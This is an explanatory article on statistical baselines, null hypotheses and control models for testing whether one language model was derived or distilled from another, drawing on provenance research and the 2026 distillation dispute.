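# Baselines and controls for testing whether one AI model descends from another

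## What does a claim of descent say, and why can a similarity score alone not support it?

Model provenance testing is the study of whether one AI language model descends from another. A language model is a program that continues text. A developer can make a new one from an old one by training the old model's internal numbers further, or by training a separate model on text that the old one produced. Licences and terms of service often restrict both. Developers seldom publish a model's full history, and outsiders can usually see little beyond its answers, so the case for descent tends to rest on a single score for how similar the two models' answers are.

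Suppose an investigator sends the same 1,000 prompts to two models, A and B, and both give the same next word on 780 of them. The developer of A says that B is a copy. Whether 78% agreement is high depends on how often two models agree when neither is a copy of the other, and the investigator hasn't measured that.

### What the number measures

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output. Pretraining first sets these weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's prediction of each next word in a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on narrower material, such as good answers to users' questions. Most models that people talk to have been fine-tuned.

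At every step a model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. After "The capital of France is" nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris"; after "My neighbour has bought a" it spreads over hundreds of tokens. The simplest similarity score compares only the most probable token. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, define it as the share of prompts on which the two models' choices coincide:

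$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(A(x_j)=B(x_j)\big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th of $T$ prompts, and the summed term is 1 when the two models match on that prompt and 0 when they don't. Nikolić and colleagues leave out prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model will complete with "be". A score of 0.78 on a set full of such prompts would be very weak evidence of descent.

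Other scores use the log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a whole text. If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text has probability 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the text is more predictable for that model. An investigator can take text that A wrote and compute its log-likelihood under B.

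Sending more prompts makes either kind of score more precise but does not show what caused it. The standard error of a 78% agreement rate is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and about 0.13 with 100,000.

### Six causes of resemblance

Claiming that model B descends from model A means claiming that B resembles A because somebody made B from A. Resemblance can have at least six causes, and an accuser normally has only the first two in this list in mind.

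- Derivation: A's weights → further training → B. The developer of B starts from A's weights, and since fine-tuning mostly adapts a model to a new task, much of A's behaviour survives.
- Distillation: A → A's answers → B's training set → B. A is the teacher and B the student. The weights of A never change hands.
- A shared base model: base model P → A, and P → B. Two developers fine-tune the same P, and neither touches the other's work.
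- Shared public data: web text → A, and the same web text → B. Each developer pretrains from scratch on overlapping material.
- The same correct answers: a fact → A's answer, and the same fact → B's answer. Two good models will both put Paris in France.
- Indirect exposure: A → text that A's users post online → a later crawl of the web → B's training set → B.

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether B would be different if A had never existed. B would be exactly the same if the two models only share a base, data or a right answer, but different if B was derived or distilled from A. Indirect exposure is harder to classify. A did influence B, because without A the crawl would have been slightly different and so would B. But terms of service forbid, and accusers allege, deliberately collecting A's answers, which B's developer did not set out to do. If the developers of A and B both trained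 on the answers of a third model, C, then A and B are siblings and neither influenced the other.

Distillation can use very little data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The resulting model is both a student of o1 and a derivative of Qwen. It should agree often with other fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B, and o1 would account for only part of that agreement.

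*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained independently on similar data can behave more like each other than a model and its derivative do. Ranking pairs by similarity would then place the independently trained pair above the pair linked by descent. Nikolić and colleagues expect the same problem in specialised fields, where two medical diagnosis models built separately may give very similar outputs because the subject allows little variation. They also conclude that no fixed level of agreement indicates descent, since a true derivative's score depends on how heavily its developer fine-tuned it and for what task.

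Log-likelihood does no better when used alone. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested it on students whose teachers they knew, because they had done the distilling themselves. They fine-tuned four small models on the outputs of three teachers (Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B) and kept the 19 students that had improved. For each student they then scored text from four candidate teachers, so that guessing would be right 25% of the time. Raw log-likelihood picked the true teacher for 28.6% of the Llama students and for none of the Qwen or GPT-OSS students. The explanation that Rawat and colleagues give is that the score can favour text that is easy to predict in general. A candidate with very regular prose will do well under every student, whoever taught it. (Identification became nearly perfect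 once they subtracted the score under a reference checkpoint, an earlier or otherwise unexposed model of the student's own line.)

### Three null hypotheses for one score

A statistical test for descent is used to try to reject a null hypothesis, which is an explanation of the evidence that doesn't involve descent. "B does not descend from A" is too vague to be a null hypothesis because it doesn't specify how similar the two models should be. It must also state why they might be similar, and three versions cover most disputes. Under the independent null, A and B share no weights, and neither developer is known to have trained on the other model's outputs. Under the shared-data null, the same conditions hold, but the developers used overlapping public data. Under the shared-base null, both developers fine-tuned the same base model, and neither used the other's finished model.

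Each null has its own reference distribution, which is the spread of similarity scores among pairs of models known to lack the alleged descent. The figures below are invented and assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve. For comparison, suppose true parent-and-derivative pairs average 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

| Null hypothesis | Average score | Standard deviation | p-value of a score of 0.78 | Pairs wrongly flagged at a cut-off of 0.75 | Likelihood ratio, derivation against the null |
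|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.00000002 | almost none | 2.7 million |
| Shared data only | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 5% | 7 |
| Shared base only | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 76% | 0.9 |

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the one observed. Among independent pairs, a score of 0.78 or higher would occur about twice in a hundred million. Among shared-base pairs, 61% score that high, so 0.78 is slightly below average. An accuser could therefore report a tiny p-value that is correct for independent pairs but doesn't rebut a defendant who says both models started from the same open model. The p-value is also not the probability that the defendant is innocent, because it is calculated by assuming a particular kind of innocence, in this case that the models are independent.

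The false-positive rate is the share of cases without descent that a test wrongly flags. It describes a decision rule, such as "flag every pair above 0.75", whereas a p-value describes a single observed score. The rate also depends on which pairs without descent are tested. In the table, the same rule has a rate of practically zero, 5% or 76%, and a developer could advertise it by quoting only the first figure. *Stemma* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a model's origin, guards against this by including hard negatives in its benchmark. These are groups of models based on Alibaba's Qwen that have similar architectures and training recipes but separate origins. The paper also reports how many true cases the method catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a false claim can have serious legal and reputational consequences.

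A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed score if B descends from A, divided by its probability under the null. For a continuous score, it is the ratio of the heights of the two probability curves at that score. A ratio of 7 means that the score is seven times as probable under derivation as under shared data. Somebody who began with odds of 1 to 20 that B derives from A, and who could rule out a shared base, should move to 7 to 20, or about a 26% chance. That is much weaker support for derivation than a p-value of 0.02 might suggest. Against the shared-base null the ratio is 0.9, so the score very slightly favours a shared base over derivation.

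An investigator should use the null hypothesis that predicts the most resemblance among those the known facts leave open. If A and B plainly come from different base models, the shared-base null is ruled out, and the investigator should test against the shared-data null instead. If nobody outside knows what B's developer started from, the score of 0.78 in this example supports only the claim that A and B are connected in some way.

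Published tests reject different null hypotheses, and the word "unrelated" can obscure the difference. In the test by Nikolić and colleagues, the null is that B agrees with A no more often than with a given control model, which the tester assumes is not B's parent. Rejecting it for every control shows that B is closer to A than to any of those controls. If all the controls come from other base models, a model that only shares A's base can pass the test as easily as a true derivative of A. Kuditipudi and colleagues test a different null, that B is statistically independent of the randomised training run that produced A. They avoid the problem of shared data by looking for traces of the order in which A's training examples came.

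### The dispute of 2026 and the evidence from access records

In 2026, distillation became a subject of dispute between the American and Chinese governments. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that the charges lacked a factual basis and that many American firms had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies. Distillation itself is not illegal, as The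 Straits Times points out, and developers everywhere use it. The dispute is about covertly collecting model outputs in violation of a provider's terms. Because sanctions are possible, a mistaken finding of descent could seriously harm a company.

The developers' accusations, however, rest mainly on records of who used their services. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of common infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from other companies. Accounts that Anthropic ties to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior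 staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The statement does not compare Claude's outputs with those of the accused models.

A second accusation came in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that the letter attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. These figures also count accounts and exchanges. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a companion to an October 2026 report, labels all these counts allegations by the provider. It also remarks that "convergence does not establish causation" in discussing the narrowing gap between Chinese and American benchmark results, which some people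 read as a sign of copying.

Access records and similarity scores provide evidence about different parts of the distillation process. Access records can show that A's answers reached somebody connected with B's developer. They are weaker evidence that the answers were used to train B, because a company can buy answers for other reasons. For example, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, mentions that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. The content of the prompts can help distinguish between these uses. Anthropic describes bulk requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, and it is hard to see much use for the responses other than as training data. A similarity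 score compares only A and B, so it cannot show how they came to be similar.

Both kinds of evidence can also implicate the wrong party. Proxy services resell access to many customers, and Anthropic describes one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. But output tests appeal to outsiders in large part because anyone who can query both models can repeat them, whereas only the provider holds the logs.

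Dates provide a simple check on either kind, since a teacher has to exist before its student. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Those two entries could apply only to later versions of the DeepSeek models, and even then the advisory's dates would be wrong.

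## Which models can be treated as independent, and how alike are they?

The independent null needs a reference distribution built from pairs of models that an investigator can safely call independent. Few pairs of current models qualify. The pairs that clearly do consist of models that are several years old and weak by today's standards, and a baseline built from them would make ordinary scores look suspicious.

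### Weights, data and dates

To certify that models A and B are independent, an investigator would have to know that each developer started from its own random weights and that neither training set contained the other model's outputs. The weights are easier to check, because anyone can compare the files if both models are open to download. If they aren't, the investigator has to rely on what the developers say. Training data is much harder to check, because few developers publish everything they trained on, and those who do often list datasets partly generated by other models.

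Investigators can sometimes use dates to rule out descent without help from developers. A model whose training ended before the alleged teacher produced any output can't have learned from it, so it can serve as a date control whatever its training data contained. To test a claim that B learned from A, the investigator scores how similar A is to several models that predate it and checks whether B is closer to A than they are.

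A control model's release date is a safe bound because its training must have ended by then. The control should be a downloadable file or a dated version, since a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. Other models may have learned from the teacher before its release, because developers use unreleased models to write training data and outside testers may get access months early. A control may also have learned from the teacher's predecessors. For example, a model released shortly before GPT-5 may have learned from GPT-4 and picked up any habits of phrasing that the two GPT models share. The strictest cut-off for the control's release is therefore the date of the first output from any model in the teacher's line.

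A difference in release dates rules out descent in only one direction. A 2023 model can't descend from a 2026 model, but the 2026 model may have been trained on the 2023 model's answers, which would raise their similarity score just as much. Dates alone can rule out both directions only if both models were trained on data from before machine-written text became common.

That means roughly before 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran automatic detectors on the pages and used a statistical model to correct for the detectors' error rates. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text was near zero before 2022 and about 24% in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). Since January 2025 it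 has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the sites best connected to the rest of the web and 27.5% on the least connected, so a developer who favours well-known sites will collect less of this text. The detectors don't identify which model wrote a page, so the study doesn't show how much of A's output reached B. But a developer who crawls the web today can hardly promise that a training set is free of other models' text.

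The most clearly independent pairs are therefore models trained on text from 2021 or earlier. They are far less capable than the models in any current dispute, so they set the baseline too low. Weaker models agree less often on the right answer because they get more questions wrong. Their mistakes are also less alike, according to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. A current model could exceed this baseline simply because it is more capable, even if it doesn't descend from the model it is compared with.

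### Declared dependencies among current models

Another option might be to use current models and check their histories. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) tried to trace the histories of four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the research institute Ai2, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Their system, ModSleuth, uses Claude Code to read official papers, model pages, dataset pages and training code. It records each model or dataset that helped make another, with the supporting source, then repeats the search for every upstream model or dataset.

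ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a separate automated check confirmed, while the best general-purpose AI system given the same task found 314. The whole graph has 2,526 models and datasets and 9,112 links. Olmo 3 Instruct has 409 upstream items, some eight steps away.

Only 28 of the 1,654 confirmed links that lead back from the four releases connect one model's weights to another's, while 350 run through operations on training data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering it. An investigator who checked only for separate weights would miss most of the ways one model has shaped another. Not all 350 links amount to distillation. A model that filters web pages affects which text the student is trained on but doesn't write that text, so it should have less effect on a similarity score. Between 75% and 82% of each release's links lead outside the organisation that made it.

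DR Tulu could be mistaken for a valid control in a case about Claude. The main text of its paper says that OpenAI models generated the training data, but an appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Using DR Tulu as a control would therefore probably put a model trained on Claude's outputs among those presumed independent of Claude.

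Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super come from separate developers, but both developers used mathematical training data that versions of Alibaba's Qwen had written or rewritten. The two models could count as an independent pair and still resemble each other because both trained on Qwen's output.

Adhikesaven and colleagues stress that they can recover only what developers declare, so their counts are a lower bound. A model whose developer discloses little can therefore look more independent than a well-documented one, so missing documentation should count against using a model as a control.

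### Agreement that accuracy alone produces

Even perfectly independent models agree a lot if they are both usually right. Take two models that answer four-option questions, each with accuracy $a$. Assume that their errors are independent and that each model's wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options. They agree if both are right, which has probability $a^2$, or if both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option:

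$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{3}$$

At 90% accuracy this gives 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 81.3%. At 60% it gives 0.36 + 0.16/3, or 41.3%. Agreement of 81% is therefore what we would expect by chance from two models at 90% accuracy, but far above chance for two models at 60%.

Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

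The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, and not just their top choices. For each question $x$ in the set $D$, it is the chance that one random draw from each model's probabilities would give the same option $o$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ generalises the calculation above. It replaces accuracy with $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probability that each model gives to the right option, and lets the number of options $|O(x)|$ vary:

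$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a positive value means that they agree more often. Suppose that two fully confident models with 90% accuracy agree on 88% of questions, and two with 60% accuracy agree on 62%. The raw agreement rates differ by 26 points, but $\kappa_p$ is 0.36 for the more accurate pair and 0.35 for the other.

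On this measure, an exact copy of a model scores 1 against the original only if the model always puts all its probability on one option. When a model splits its probability evenly between two options, two draws from it match only half the time, so it scores below 1 even against itself. An investigator should check a model's score against itself before calling its score against another model low.

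CAPA also assumes that all questions are equally hard, which is not true of any real exam. For example, two unrelated models might each be 95% accurate on the easy half of a test and 25% accurate on the hard half, with independent errors within each half. Their overall accuracy is 60%, so the formula above predicts 41.3% agreement. They actually agree on 90.3% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 57.7% overall, which gives a $\kappa_p$ of 0.28 even though the models are unrelated.

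Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers item } i \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ sets how easy the item is, $a_i$ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The method treats each answer option as a separate item, so it also accounts for wrong options that nearly every model tends to pick. On two public leaderboards, most of the excess agreement that earlier methods had found shrank substantially once the null accounted for difficulty, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

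The excess may still have been real, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI models, the excess agreement among them shrank to noise, because a mistake they all shared made the question look hard. The excess reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible null can account for any pattern of agreement.

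In one analysis of a Hugging Face leaderboard, each model was given two abilities instead of one, and the models fell into two clusters that matched their families and contributors better than their strengths in particular subjects. A null that included the second ability would explain away the connection that a descent test is meant to detect. It seems best to allow for difficulty but not for family, and to estimate difficulty from a broad set of models that excludes the two being tested.

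### Agreement on wrong answers

A simpler way to exclude agreement on right answers is to look only at questions that both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and for 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate. Errors were also strongly correlated among 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

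A p-value computed against random choice would therefore suggest a connection between practically any two models. The averages aren't a clean independent baseline either, because the leaderboards include obviously related models. For example, two Llama models, one of which adds vision to an earlier text model, shared 97% of their errors on Helm.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see what predicts shared errors, and the results help to quantify the cost of old controls. For two Helm models from different companies that are each one standard deviation below average in accuracy, the coefficients imply that they choose the same wrong option about 52% of the time. For two that are one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. A strong suspect compared with weak controls could thus exceed the baseline by 20 points or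 so for no reason except its strength. (The effect of accuracy was considerably smaller on Hugging Face, where a shared company or architecture added 7 or 8 points.)

Stronger models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues still found this trend when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, to keep distillation and continued training from distorting the result. The trend also appeared within individual subjects. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

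One innocent explanation is that good models have mostly the same few blind spots left. But stronger models are also newer on the whole, and their developers have had more machine-written text to train on. Comparing across developers doesn't remove that influence, given how many dependencies cross company lines. If distillation between companies causes part of the trend, then current models are too alike to provide an independent baseline, and a real student could hide among them. Old controls would produce false accusations and current ones would miss real cases. Until someone separates the two causes, an investigator should probably report a result against both kinds of control. (Training twin models from scratch on a known corpus avoids the problem, though at a much smaller scale.)

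One pair of models on HELM shows how hard it is to verify that current control models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. There were about 3,100 such questions, or 22% of the test, and the models' answers differed on about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

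A rule of "no known connection" would count this pair as independent, though hardly anyone would believe that it is. Dropping the pair because of its score would still be circular, since an investigator can make any suspect look unusual by removing the highest scores from the reference distribution. It is safer to fix the inclusion rules before computing any scores, and then to report the result with and without such pairs.

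### Open-ended answers

Most people don't use chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions, and accusations of copying often rest on prose. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. In their main comparison, 25 models each answered 100 such prompts, 50 times per prompt. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

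Answers by different models to the same prompt had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some of their product descriptions shared whole phrases. But DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so its similarity to GPT-4o is weak evidence that DeepSeek copied OpenAI.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that this only illustrates the scale and isn't a matched baseline. Random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so they share neither topic nor vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a more demanding baseline from the original data. It pairs answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time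 to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

They identified such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the embeddings into clusters and compared answers from different clusters. For 15 prompts, a language model labelled the main idea of each answer. The median similarity was 0.72 with clusters and 0.70 with labels. So answering the same prompt raises the score from about 0.11 to about 0.7, even when the ideas differ.

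An effect does remain. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8, two to three times the share of different-idea pairs (20% to 32%). But the 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model, generated with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so it is better evidence of how much a model repeats itself than of how much different models converge.

Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these prompts are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers and discarded it, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. For testing descent, the relevant comparison is with other models on the same prompts, so a human baseline isn't essential.

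Another of the original measurements suggests that models differ. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt, picked the 50 that were most alike, and found that about 8 models had written them. If every model had its own distinct style and ideas, the number would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them. The measured number is between the two, so the answers do depend somewhat on the model.

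### How a classifier can still tell the models apart

A trained classifier can tell some chat models apart by their answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

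This is compatible with the finding that models all write much the same thing, because the two methods measure different properties of a text. Embedding similarity mostly reflects topic and meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts score 0.111 if the same model wrote both and 0.109 if different models did, so which model wrote them hardly affects the score. The classifier relies heavily on word choice. When Sun and colleagues stripped the punctuation and shuffled the words of every answer, a classifier trained on the jumbled text was still right 88.9% of the time. For example, two models can both compare time to a river and still differ in how often they write "certainly" or "according to".

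Many small differences can also be enough to tell two models apart. Suppose that two models differ in 400 independent habits, each by only a fifth of a standard deviation. A guess at which model wrote a text would be right 54% of the time using one habit, and about 98% of the time using all 400.

High accuracy in telling two models apart is no evidence that they are independent. A classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its own fine-tuned version 96.8% of the time. Low accuracy doesn't establish descent either. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base models from Meta and Google on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance, although neither model descends from the other.

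Another test in the same paper could be misread as a finding of descent. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chat models, left out one of the six at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and asked it to label the missing model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. But the classifier has to choose one of the five, so some model will always come out as the closest match. When the missing model was GPT-4o, the classifier attributed 55.9% of its answers to Phi-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before Microsoft published Phi-4, so GPT-4o can hardly have learned from it. Influence in the other direction is quite possible, since Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a large amount of synthetic data.

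## How alike are models that share only public data?

A developer accused of copying can answer that the models are alike because both companies trained on the same public text. To test that answer, an investigator needs pairs of models that share public data but where neither descends from the other. The research group EleutherAI released several such pairs in 2023. In one pair, the two models agree with each other more often than one of them agrees with a fine-tuned version of itself.

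### The Pythia twins

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes how EleutherAI trained language models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. EleutherAI then removed near-duplicate documents from a copy of the Pile and trained all eight sizes again on that copy, so each model has a counterpart of the same size.

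Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often other models chose the same next token as pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion weights. They used the agreement score $\mu$ from Nikolić and colleagues, with passages from the Pile as prompts.

| Model compared with pythia-1.4b | Relation to it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-sft-full | fine-tuned from it | 0.8205 |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | twin, trained separately | 0.7976 |
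| pythia1.4B-finetuned-on-lamini-docs | fine-tuned from it | 0.7714 |
| phi-2 | highest of ten unrelated models | 0.6453 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | lowest of ten unrelated models | 0.4875 |

The twin falls between the two fine-tuned models, so any cut-off low enough to flag both of them also flags the twin. The ten unrelated models average 0.58, and the twin is about four standard deviations above that. Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate that a test with those ten as controls would give the twins a p-value of about 0.00001. This would correctly indicate that the twins have something in common, but neither is a derivative of the other. One twin and two fine-tuned models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but they show that high agreement doesn't require descent.

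Kuditipudi and colleagues also cite a result from Jin and colleagues, whose similarity method uses prompts crafted to draw a particular answer from one model and counts how often they work on another. Prompts made for Mistral-7B-v0.1 worked on Mistral-7B-v0.2 70% of the time, more often than on any fine-tuned version of v0.1. Kuditipudi and colleagues treat the two Mistral models as independent, but this is harder to check than for the Pythia twins because Mistral hasn't published its training data.

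### What the twins share besides data

The twins share much more than public data. They have the same architecture (the layout of the network), the same training code and settings, and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Models from two competing companies would normally differ in most of these ways.

Tokenizer differences alone could widen the gap between the twin and the unrelated models. If one model's next token is "inter" and another's is "international", a literal comparison counts a mismatch even when both models are about to write the same word. This can't happen between the twins, which share a tokenizer. Five of the ten unrelated models are chat or instruction-tuned versions, while both twins are base models. Those five average 0.56 and the other five 0.61, so some of the gap may come from comparing a base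 model with chat models.

The corpora overlap almost completely. Counted with the models' own tokenizer, the full Pile has 334 billion tokens, and the standard model was trained on about 90% of it once. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion tokens, and the other model was trained on it for about one and a half passes. Both models were therefore trained on mostly the same documents, with different amounts of repetition.

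The twins may also have started from the same random weights. Training code generates these weights from a number called a seed, so two runs with the same architecture and seed start out identical. Kuditipudi and colleagues call the twins independent because the order of one model's training examples is unrelated to the order of the other's, but the starting weights could still match. EleutherAI saved each model before its first training step, so an investigator can check by comparing the two files. Shared starting weights wouldn't make either twin a descendant of the other, but the twins would share more than data and a training recipe.

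The prompts probably raise the two models' score too. Both models had trained on Pile text, and they would continue a passage identically if both had memorised it. Fine-tuning makes a model less likely to reproduce such text, which lowers a true derivative's score. A fairer comparison would use text written after EleutherAI assembled the Pile in 2020, or questions like those people ask the suspect model.

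### How far other training runs agree

A different measure gives a similar result. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities that two models give to the next token $s$, and not just their top choices:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence between two models is zero when their probabilities are identical. If one model gives two possible words 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

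In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the divergence between two models from the log-likelihoods they give to 10,000 Pile passages. They subtracted each model's average and each passage's average from these log-likelihoods, then took half the mean squared difference between the two models' remaining values. Dividing by passage length gives bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character of English.

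| Pair | Median divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia models with 410 million weights and different seeds | 0.12 |
| A model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| A model and its copy compressed to 8-bit weights | 0.44 |
| Two models of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 |
| Two models picked at random | 2.2 |

A rule that treated a divergence below 0.40 as a sign of descent would flag almost every pair that differs only in its seed, since divergence hardly varies among those pairs, and would miss half of the real fine-tuned models. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because the seed pairs all come from one small model tested on the kind of text it trained on, while the fine-tuned and compressed models come from many families.

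Kishino and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different sizes, all of which Biderman and colleagues had trained on the same documents in the same order. The model with 410 million weights diverges from the 1-billion-weight model by 0.28 bits per byte, from the 2.8-billion-weight model by 1.0, and from the 6.9-billion-weight model by 1.7, which approaches the divergence between a random pair. Shared data therefore doesn't guarantee a close match, and much of the closeness of the seed pairs must come from their common size and recipe.

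The seed pairs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained nine further versions of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million weights, using new seeds for the starting weights and the data order. The paper compared the versions' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. Models that are nearly interchangeable on running text can therefore still give different answers to many exam questions, so a shared-data baseline from one kind of prompt shouldn't be used for another.

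In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) computed the KL divergence between versions of a model trained with different seeds, at 4,662 positions in Pile text that the models hadn't trained on. The versions agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words they ended up further apart than before training, when every model spreads its probability almost evenly. Prompts that end just before a function word will therefore make any two models look related. Prompts that end just before a rare noun should give a lower baseline and make a real connection easier to detect.

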